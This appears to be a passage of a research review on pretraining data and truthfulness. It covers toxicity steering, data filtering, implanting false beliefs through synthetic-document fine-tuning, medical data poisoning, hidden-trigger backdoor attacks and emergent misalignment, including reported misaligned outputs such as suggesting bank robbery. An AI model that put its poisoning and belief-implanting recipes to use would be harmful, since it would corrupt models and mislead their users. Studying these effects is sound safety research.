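Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output right after pretraining, but users almost always use models that have also been post-trained. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether toxic text in pretraining might make toxicity easier to remove later.

Their reasoning starts from the shortage of room inside a model. It has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts can't all be at right angles. Li and colleagues call the overlap entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1, then the entanglement of that concept is

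*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over every other concept *j*.

Researchers can steer a model away from toxicity without disturbing anything else if the toxicity direction has a cosine similarity of zero with every other concept's direction. If the similarity with another concept's direction is 0.8, pushing the activations ten units away from toxicity also moves them eight units along that other direction, and the model may lose abilities that depend on it.

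Some overlap is unavoidable. For *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)). Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to represent 12 sequences in four dimensions, for which this limit is 0.43, but most sequences had an entanglement of about 0.8. Sequences that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, but their entanglement fell towards the same level as the researchers added more examples of them. By analogy, if a filter leaves only traces of toxic text, the model's toxicity direction could overlap heavily with harmless concepts.

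The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan share of the data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. General knowledge barely changed, with scores between 31.2% and 32.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects where guessing would score 25%, when the researchers compared models at equal amounts of training. The models got better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan rose.

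Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, to distinguish toxic from harmless statements. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none. The gain was concentrated in a group of highly accurate heads, which matters because the team's steering method changes only the 30 most accurate heads.

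The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity is the Perspective score, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of Toxigen prompts. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a treatment that raises loss has made the model worse at predicting it.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
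|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With even weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model, and less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan data. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

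Other kinds of post-training showed the same pattern to varying degrees. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left the clean model at 38.9 and the 10% model at 27.5. Ordinary fine-tuning left them almost level, at 39.3 and 37.6. The researchers also ran an automated attack that searches for prompts that make a model produce harmful text. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. Strong steering reduced that to 46% on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model.

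The results agree with one another better than they agree with the entanglement explanation. If toxicity overlapped less with other concepts in the mixed model, a given amount of steering should have damaged that model less. But weak steering raised the loss equally in both models, and medium and strong steering raised it about twice as much in the mixed one. It is fairer to compare the models when they are equally toxic. On Toxigen, the mixed model does much better by that comparison. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the two are nearly tied: strong steering brought the clean model to a toxicity score of 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, and medium steering brought the mixed model to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85. Li and colleagues also calculated entanglement only in the tiny transformer and relied on probe accuracy for Olmo, so entanglement remains a reasonable guess at the mechanism.

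For falsehood, the experiment supports the general idea that a model may need to know a bad thing well to be trained out of it, as those who would include false text and rely on post-training hope. But a model can recognise 4chan text almost immediately by its slang and tone, which is rarely possible with a false claim. Steering also needs a direction that reliably controls behaviour, and the general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found made answers slightly worse when they steered along it. 4chan surely contains plenty of false claims, but Li and colleagues did not check whether reading them made Olmo less truthful.

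### Rewriting harmful pages

Deleting a harmful page also deletes whatever else was on it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore combined filtering with rewriting. A classifier scored web pages for harm, and a language model rewrote harmful ones to explain the danger or add missing context, producing about 100 billion tokens of new text. The team turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, then rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons. They also tagged harmful passages, a form of labelling discussed in a later section.

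With the whole package, attempts to draw harmful output from a 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. That drop can't be attributed to filtering alone, because everything else in the package may have contributed. There is some reason to think filtering alone would have done worse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites the study, along with those of Longpre and Li, as evidence that training on less toxic text reduces toxicity but makes it harder to align a model's responses to toxic queries.

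Rewriting can also remove useful information. One original page was the caption to a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, which mentioned that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history, often connected to racism. This adds moral context that the caption lacked, but the portion that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the place, the date and the souvenirs. The popularity of the souvenirs was the best evidence on the page of how ordinary people regarded these killings.

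The same treatment would turn a forum post about microchips into something like a fact-check. A model trained on the result would learn that the rumour exists and why it is wrong, and would be less likely to repeat it. But it would learn the rumour only with the refutation attached, which is the form Mill distrusted. Nobody has rewritten pretraining text to test whether this makes a model worse at talking to people who believe the rumour.

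Adding good text may also achieve much of what people expect from removing bad text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI could reduce the influence of web text about misbehaving AI, with and without also filtering out discussion of AI. Filtering improved results only marginally in most settings, and not at all when the researchers added the synthetic text in a further round of pretraining at the end. They concluded that the gain did not justify the complexity of filtering or the risk of losing useful data. Similarly, a developer worried about a rumour might do better to add good explanations of it than to remove every page that repeats it, although a model's factual beliefs may not respond in the same way as its attitude to AI.

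### Unfiltered text and enough compute

All these studies assume that developers should filter something. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether developers need to filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of several sizes repeatedly on each version to see how good a model it could produce with unlimited computing power.

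The unfiltered sample was the worst choice with little compute and the best with a lot. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss on it than on any of the five filtered versions, while the smallest model, with 15 million, showed no sign of doing so for four of them. The result held for samples of up to 10 billion tokens, though larger samples needed more training before the unfiltered text gave a lower loss. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens and estimate that using no filter would be best at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so most developers still have good reason to filter.

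Large models tolerated even deliberate junk. The researchers added documents with the words in random order, totaling several times the original sample, and the 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than without them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can learn from it.

Mohri and colleagues measured loss on three collections of web, educational and synthetic text, and found similar but noisier results on a few easy question sets. They did not test truthfulness, and a model can predict educational prose very well and still repeat a popular myth. They say that non-factual content that looks just like high-quality text could be harmful. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will probably learn it.

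Their own theory suggests why this case is different. They prove that a simple linear model with enough capacity can learn from several sources at once without any loss, provided that it can tell from the input which source it is dealing with. Random strings and scrambled pages are recognizable within a few words, but not before. The model trained with scrambled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the words are in order. A false claim in good prose may contain nothing that identifies it as false.

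Mohri and colleagues argue that such content is fairly rare in Common Crawl. They searched for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 refuted it. In medical genetics the figures were 2.80 and 0.23, and in world religions 5.89 and none. These results are reassuring about textbook facts, but Mohri and colleagues call the study very brief. The balance could also be quite different for vaccines or elections, which attract more propaganda than astronomy does.

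They also work out when a filter would help, using a deliberately crude picture of a large model. Suppose that the model answers a question by a vote among its training documents, in which documents more similar to the question count for more. Let *p* be the right answer's share of the vote. A filter keeps a fraction *t* of the votes for the right answer and a fraction *f* of the votes for wrong ones, so the right answer's new share is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Dividing top and bottom by *t*, and writing *r* for *f*/*t*, gives

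new share = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

The filter helps if *r* is below 1, meaning that it removes proportionally more of the wrong documents than the right ones. How much it helps depends on *p*. A filter that keeps 90% of the right documents and 45% of the wrong ones has an *r* of 0.5. If the right answer already had 90% of the vote, this filter adds little, raising its share to about 95%. If the right answer had only 30%, as it might for an obscure rumour that nobody has debunked, the filter is valuable, raising its share to 46%.

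Seen this way, Gururangan's finding considerably weakens the idea that quality filters protect models from misinformation. A filter that scores reliable and unreliable news alike has an *r* of about 1, so the right answer's share stays about the same however much text the filter removes. A filter that kept polished disinformation and discarded clumsy corrections would have an *r* above 1 and would lower that share. However, the voting picture ignores an important factor by treating every document as if it came from the same speaker. In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, models that had information about the speaker did better than a simple count of votes would allow.

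### Removing a whole subject

The best evidence that models can do without certain text comes from studies that remove a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter used only a list of terms and removed any document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining.

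The filtered models learned little about the subject and showed no loss of ability elsewhere. Fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens about the subject did not fully supply the missing knowledge, whereas a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can typically undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. This supports one of the main arguments for truth-only training, that what a model never learned is hard to elicit later.

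The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues considered this a weakness, but it is mildly encouraging for truth-only training. A model trained without a rumour would normally first encounter it in a user's message, and this result suggests that the model could work with what the user says. However, being able to use information doesn't mean the model can judge it, so it might use a false claim as readily as a true one.

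Anthropic got a weaker result when it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. The study did not test whether the filtered model could recognise or refuse dangerous requests.

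The classifier that did best on the researchers' test documents was a large model with written instructions on what counted as harmful. When they used it as a second check on flagged pages, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they had used for testing, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt. Truth would be even harder to define, and a classifier that did well on clear examples of true and false statements might do badly on the web.

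Rathi and Radford tested what a model can do with a subject that was filtered out of its training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Some of their filters removed whole documents. Others worked on single tokens, so filtering a history article with one medical sentence affected only that sentence. One token-level filter left the medical tokens in the context but didn't train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a blank marker.

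Replacing tokens was very effective. An ordinary model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match the largest filtered model at predicting medical text, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. On two medical exams the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores outside biology and medicine held up.

The filtered models could still tell when a text was medical. Linear probes separated medical from other tokens nearly as well in these models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with blank markers refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without starting to refuse ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests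 almost as often as medical ones. So the method of filtering matters, but a model can learn to decline questions about a subject it knows little about.

Before that refusal training, the filtered models made up answers to health questions instead of admitting ignorance. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed dry lips as a possible symptom of heart disease. Truth-only training would carry a similar risk if the filter were too broad. Removing every page that mentions a vaccine rumour would also remove many sound pages about vaccines, and the model might then make up falsehoods about them.

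### Unfamiliar subjects and familiar falsehoods

These results seem to contradict the work on toxicity, where models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford think the two tasks are different. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to separate the kinds of token it was trained on from the kinds it wasn't. Toxic text is mostly made of words the model has seen many times in harmless settings, so it has to recognise toxicity from how the words are used, which it learns from examples.

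They tested this idea by using probes on the filtered models to separate text about neurology from text about infectious disease, two topics within the missing subject. The probes had trouble, and since both topics were unfamiliar, unfamiliarity could not distinguish them.

A false claim about a familiar subject is harder still. "Vaccine" and "microchip" are ordinary words, and "the vaccine contains a microchip" has the same form as any true sentence about what a vaccine contains. Only the combination is new, and new combinations are often true. "The Covid-19 vaccine contains messenger RNA" would have been just as unfamiliar as the microchip rumour to a model trained only on text from before 2020. Karbasi and colleagues' impossibility proof depends on the same difficulty.

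A model trained only on truths would therefore have to reject the rumour by reasoning from what it knows about vaccines and electronics. Perhaps it could, particularly if it were much larger than the models in these studies, but none of the ablations tests this. Their success with refusal doesn't apply here either. A developer may be happy for a model to decline every question about weapons biology, but a model that declined every question about vaccines would be useless to the person asking whether to cancel an appointment. The model has to separate the rumour from reasonable worries about vaccines, and the filtered models struggled with fine distinctions within a subject.

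## Training experiments that add false text

Researchers can add falsehoods to a model's training text far more easily than they can remove them, because they write the false text themselves and know exactly how much they added. Experiments that add false text provide the best support for training only on true text. They show that models can come to believe a wide range of false claims from training text alone, and that reasoning for longer seldom changes their answers.

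### How to implant a false belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning implants a claim by fine-tuning a model on many generated documents that take the claim for granted. To implant the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, Slocum and colleagues started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which professional bakers use that temperature. The description included background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. A language model then listed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It came up with ideas for each kind, wrote the documents, and criticised and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for roughly $80.

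The researchers mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the top of each synthetic document. The model saw the tag but did not learn to predict it. Without the web pages and the tag, models tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training, to predict the next token in all these texts, as in pretraining.

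They did this for 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility, and ran the tests of use and challenge described earlier on the models. In a smaller Llama model, they also trained a probe on many other true and false claims and checked whether it could identify the implanted claim as false.

| Grade | Example | Under challenge | Did the probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | No, for all claims |
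| Conceivable but false earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | No, for three of five claims |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Usually |
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Usually |

When a second model argued against a claim, the fine-tuned model often defended it with details from the invented world. The beliefs also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

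The false earlier events are the most informative because Llama's original training data contradicted them, yet a modest amount of later, one-sided text outweighed what the model had learned. Belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge was more brittle. The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted fairly well how deeply it would accept the claim after fine-tuning. Solid knowledge therefore offers some protection, but mainly against claims that few people would believe anyway.

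Reasoning might let a model reject a rumour it has never encountered, but it seems to help much less once a claim is in the training data. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions in its knowledge. Reasoning for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the model's belief, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it recalled that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on the implanted 450°F. The researchers suggest that models may not have been trained to question their own beliefs, in which case later models could do better.

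Belief in the implanted claims stayed level or grew with model size across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the method worked best on the largest model. GPT-4.1 has long been superseded, so the trend may not extend to current models.

Models typically came to believe a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Training on paraphrases of the original description was enough to make a model give the false answer when asked directly, but training on varied documents worked much better for getting it to use the claim elsewhere. A rumour that people retell in many forms may therefore do more harm than one they copy word for word, and it is also harder to filter out. The apparent credibility of a document's source made little difference. Warnings that a document was false protected models only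 from the least plausible claims, as the next section explains.

It is debatable whether this amounts to belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a fine-tuned model might be playing a role, and that researchers have to check an implanted belief in the same ways as any other. Slocum and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with one told to pretend that a claim was true. The pretending model gave the false answer to ordinary questions but often dropped it when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The fine-tuned models mostly kept giving the false answer, which is some evidence that they were not just pretending.

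### False claims in a prompt

A false claim affects a model much less deeply when it appears only in the prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in Qwen3-8B's instructions and recorded whether the model acted on each statement and whether it named the prompt as the source. When the ordinary model went along with a statement, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

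The researchers also examined the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point towards. When the ordinary model processed answers that relied on a false statement, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more than usual, but they did not appear in models fine-tuned on documents about the same statement. The ordinary model was therefore attributing the claim to the prompt without believing it.

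Training can make a model more likely to act on a false claim in its prompt without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model on documents about many false claims, placing each claim in the prompt before its document. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The new beliefs still held up less well when challenged than those of a model fine-tuned on a single claim.

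The training documents in this experiment never contradicted the claim that came before them. Documents in a corpus of purely true text would not contradict themselves either, so a model trained on one might also learn to take what it is told at face value. The experiment did not test this.

Models fine-tuned on a single false claim also became worse than the original at identifying whether things were real or fictional. The model trained with claims in its prompt kept most of that ability. The damage to the single-claim models was partial, since the Jacobian lens still showed signs of falsity when they processed other false claims.

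### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

Synthetic document fine-tuning adds false text at the end of training. Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University instead tested the effect of a tiny share of misinformation in pretraining data, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to TechSpot, they used the Pile, a widely used training collection, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile had more than 14 million references to these topics. The researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with convincing misinformation written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered collection produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

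The team then replaced as little as 0.001% of all training tokens with false text. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each answer judged whether it was harmful. At the 0.001% level, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field. TechSpot's figure of "over 7 percent" measures something different, the share of answers that contained incorrect information.

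The evidence at the lowest dose is fairly weak. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a *P* value of 0.038. If the misinformation had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up by chance about once in 26 tries. Carew also notes that the researchers used only one training dataset.

The altered models did about as well as unaltered ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the problem. TechSpot also reports that neither changing the prompt nor further instruction training undid the damage. Developers who leave falsehoods in the data and rely on post-training to deal with them would need better methods than these.

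The researchers' remedy screens a model's answers. It picks out medical terms and checks the claims that connect them against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, says the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content. About a fifth of what it flagged was a false alarm, judging by the precision the review reports. This approach suits medicine, which has such databases, but a database will rarely cover a new political rumour.

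In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 20 million tokens. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which was trained on that much text, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. By coincidence, Slocum and colleagues used the same number of documents to implant a single claim.

A larger corpus may do little to dilute the effect of poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested attacks that make a model misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger. The number of documents needed barely changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. However, unlike a hidden trigger, a false claim about vaccines contradicts many accurate pages in the corpus, so the number of documents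 needed to create a false belief might grow with the corpus.

### False answers in the assistant's own voice

When a model learns to predict a false forum post, it may learn only that some people write such posts. A false answer in post-training is different because it is an example of how the assistant itself should behave. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, including by praising Nazis, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

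Training on bad advice can have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, then fine-tuned copies of the model on each set. Only the wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and they did so in every field. After training on wrong car advice, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, so removing only the obvious errors would not prevent misalignment.

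*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports the same effect in OLMo 3 7B, a more recent open model. Before fine-tuning, it gave acceptable answers to test questions more than 95% of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues traced the change to characters the model had learned in pretraining. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that became more active in every misaligned version. Steering the original model along this direction caused misalignment, and steering a misaligned model the opposite way suppressed it. In ordinary text, the direction was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. On this account, training on wrong answers makes the assistant act more like one of these characters, much as Joshi and colleagues' persona hypothesis would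 predict.

A filter that kept villains out of pretraining data would have to remove a great deal of fiction and history, including much that is accurate. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether a model that had never encountered such characters would be safe from bad advice, so their results do not show that such a filter would work.

They also did not test whether the same advice would be harmless if someone other than the assistant gave it, since their correct and incorrect answers were both in the assistant's voice. Most of Slocum and colleagues' documents were by invented third parties, and they still changed what the assistant believed, so false text by others can mislead an assistant about the world. It is reasonable to infer, but not established, that the assistant's own false answers are more likely to change its character.

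Correct answers in the same training set seem to help prevent misalignment until the share of wrong answers gets too high. Wang and colleagues found that mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code answers were wrong. They also found that fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that such repairs can hide the problem instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. But when the researchers changed the road trip in a question about boredom to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They also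 trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models seemed aligned until a prompt asked them to format their answers like code, which brought the misalignment back.

Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep false answers out of the assistant's training examples, whatever they decide about web data. Wang and colleagues also recommend that developers focus on checking the data used near the end of training.

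### When the truth is in the data too

Most of these experiments are harsher than ordinary pretraining. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed with one another, and making them more consistent strengthened the belief. Krestnikov's maths experiments also suggest that a model has more trouble discounting consistent falsehoods than scattered ones. On the web, by contrast, a famous rumour appears alongside accurate accounts and rebuttals. The synthetic documents were also concentrated at the end of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that using fewer such documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, reduced the model's bias towards the implanted subject but also affected how much it accepted the claim.

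Alber and colleagues' corpus was closer to ordinary conditions because they left at least 99% of the text on each targeted field unchanged. The harm they found suggests that accurate text elsewhere in a corpus does not fully protect a model. But they replaced existing text with misinformation and did not add articles rebutting it.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) ran a more direct test in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They fine-tuned eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and matched copies on the true versions. They then asked about the capitals directly and had each model play a guessing game. The game has a board of eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule turns the answers into a choice of city, so any change in the choice must come from the answers.

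Models trained on 1,000 false statements per country preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons. But they led the game to the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matched truthful models. By the definition of belief used here, they had mostly learned to repeat the claim without fully believing it. The short, formulaic training sentences may be part of the reason, since Slocum and colleagues found that it took varied documents to get models to use a claim. The false training also caused other errors. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, correct choices in the game fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, and the false capitals account for less than half of that drop.

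The researchers then retrained the poisoned models on the true capitals. In one version, the false statements had replaced the true ones. After retraining, that model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but it got only 10.8% of the games right, slightly worse than guessing. A model that had never been poisoned got 88.4% right after the same retraining. In the other version, the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. After retraining, that model preferred the true capital 98.8% of the time and got 82.7% of the games right.

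This is the best evidence that results from one-sided training exaggerate the danger of a mixed corpus. It is far from conclusive, because it comes from one model, with three runs per version, and the versions differed in more than whether the truth stayed in the data. Tian and Rizoiu say they still need to vary those differences one at a time.

The model also repeated falsehoods even when its training data included the truth. Before correction, the model trained on both true and false statements began 121 of 165 answers with the false city. Further training on text that did not mention the countries raised that number to 146, whereas training on the true statements suppressed the false answers. If models trained on the web behave the same way, training on other subjects would not make a false claim fade, and developers would need to make sure the data includes accurate text about it.

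Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and 24 had been charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The copies trained on the original posts referred to arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Correcting the text before training prevented most of the harm, as supporters of truth-only training would expect.

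The effect of a correction depends on which error it fixes, though. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure of 183. In a follow-up, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" but gave the true figure of 24 still led to the false story in 58.3% of answers. Passages that gave the wrong figure but correctly described the people as charged never led to it. A filter that checked only the number would have let through the passages that taught the model the false story.

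## Training experiments and proposals that label false text

If developers delete or correct a false passage, the model is never trained on the original text. They could instead keep the passage and label it as false, or as one person's opinion, hoping the model learns that some people say the vaccine contains a microchip, not that it does. This would give both sides of the argument most of what they want if a label changes what a model learns from the words that follow it. Experiments so far have given mixed results.

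### Pairing false claims with corrections

The most explicit way to label a false claim is to refute it. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned models on false claims, each marked as false and paired with a correction. They call this model immunization, after the psychological finding that people who see a weakened form of a misleading argument can better resist it later. They recommend that these pairs make up 5 to 10% of the fine-tuning tokens and truthful text the rest.

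They reason that models learn the techniques of misinformation as well as its claims. These techniques include vague appeals to "some experts", citations of studies that don't exist, and questions that assume a cover-up. Deleting individual claims doesn't remove the techniques, but a model that has learned to recognize them might reject claims it has never seen.

The researchers collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had found false, and mixed them with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers. They trained four open models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters on this mix. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell by only half a point. With one of the models, Mistral 7B, they also varied the proportion of false claims in the training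 data.

| Share of false claims with corrections | TruthfulQA | False claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The 0% model had no fine-tuning, so the first row is not a proper control. Some of the jump between 0% and 2% could come from fine-tuning on the ordinary questions. The further rise from 2% to 20% is harder to explain that way, which suggests the false claims themselves had an effect.

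More importantly, Raza and colleagues do not report how often the models rejected true claims. The fact-checked claims in the training data were all false, so a model could do well by learning to contradict any claim it was shown. Doing so would also raise its TruthfulQA score, because the true answers on that benchmark tend to be denials. The researchers warn that a heavily immunized model might refuse to discuss vaccines at all.

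The same doubt applies to the test of whether the benefit spreads to other subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political ones. Before training, the four models had rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of the mixed claims, so the training seems to have helped with subjects it didn't cover. But a model that had become more likely to reject any claim, true or false, would show the same pattern. Adding a few hundred true claims to the test would show which explanation is right.

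Immunization also comes after pretraining, so these models had already learned from unlabelled web text. The fine-tuning taught them how an assistant should reply to a false claim. This is decent evidence that labelled falsehoods are useful in post-training, but it does not show that a label can stop a model from believing a text it is learning to predict.

### Sources with a track record

A label could name a text's source instead of saying outright that the text is false, and the model could learn from experience how far to trust that source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

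The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. Some training texts defined an alias, for example "xyz" as Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about the alias, for example identifying xyz as a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second tag never did.

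In a second round of training, the model saw definitions of new aliases under both tags, with no questions and answers to check them against. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the definitions with the first tag. Only the tags distinguished the two groups, so the model must have applied what it had learned about the tags earlier. It also learned to predict both kinds of definition almost equally well. This is the most encouraging result for labelling, because it shows that a model can learn a text thoroughly and still rely less on its claims.

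The effect was small, though. In the first round, false definitions made the model's answers slightly worse than having no definition, even though the training answers contradicted them, so the model partly relied on the unreliable source too. The preference for the reliable tag first became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared only when the real name came last. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under a completely new tag than with those under the reliable one, which remains unexplained.

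Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more realistic text. They took the synthetic documents they had used to implant false claims and varied who made the claims. One version attributed them to real, well-known people and institutions, another to plausible invented ones, and a third to none. Models believed the claims about equally in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

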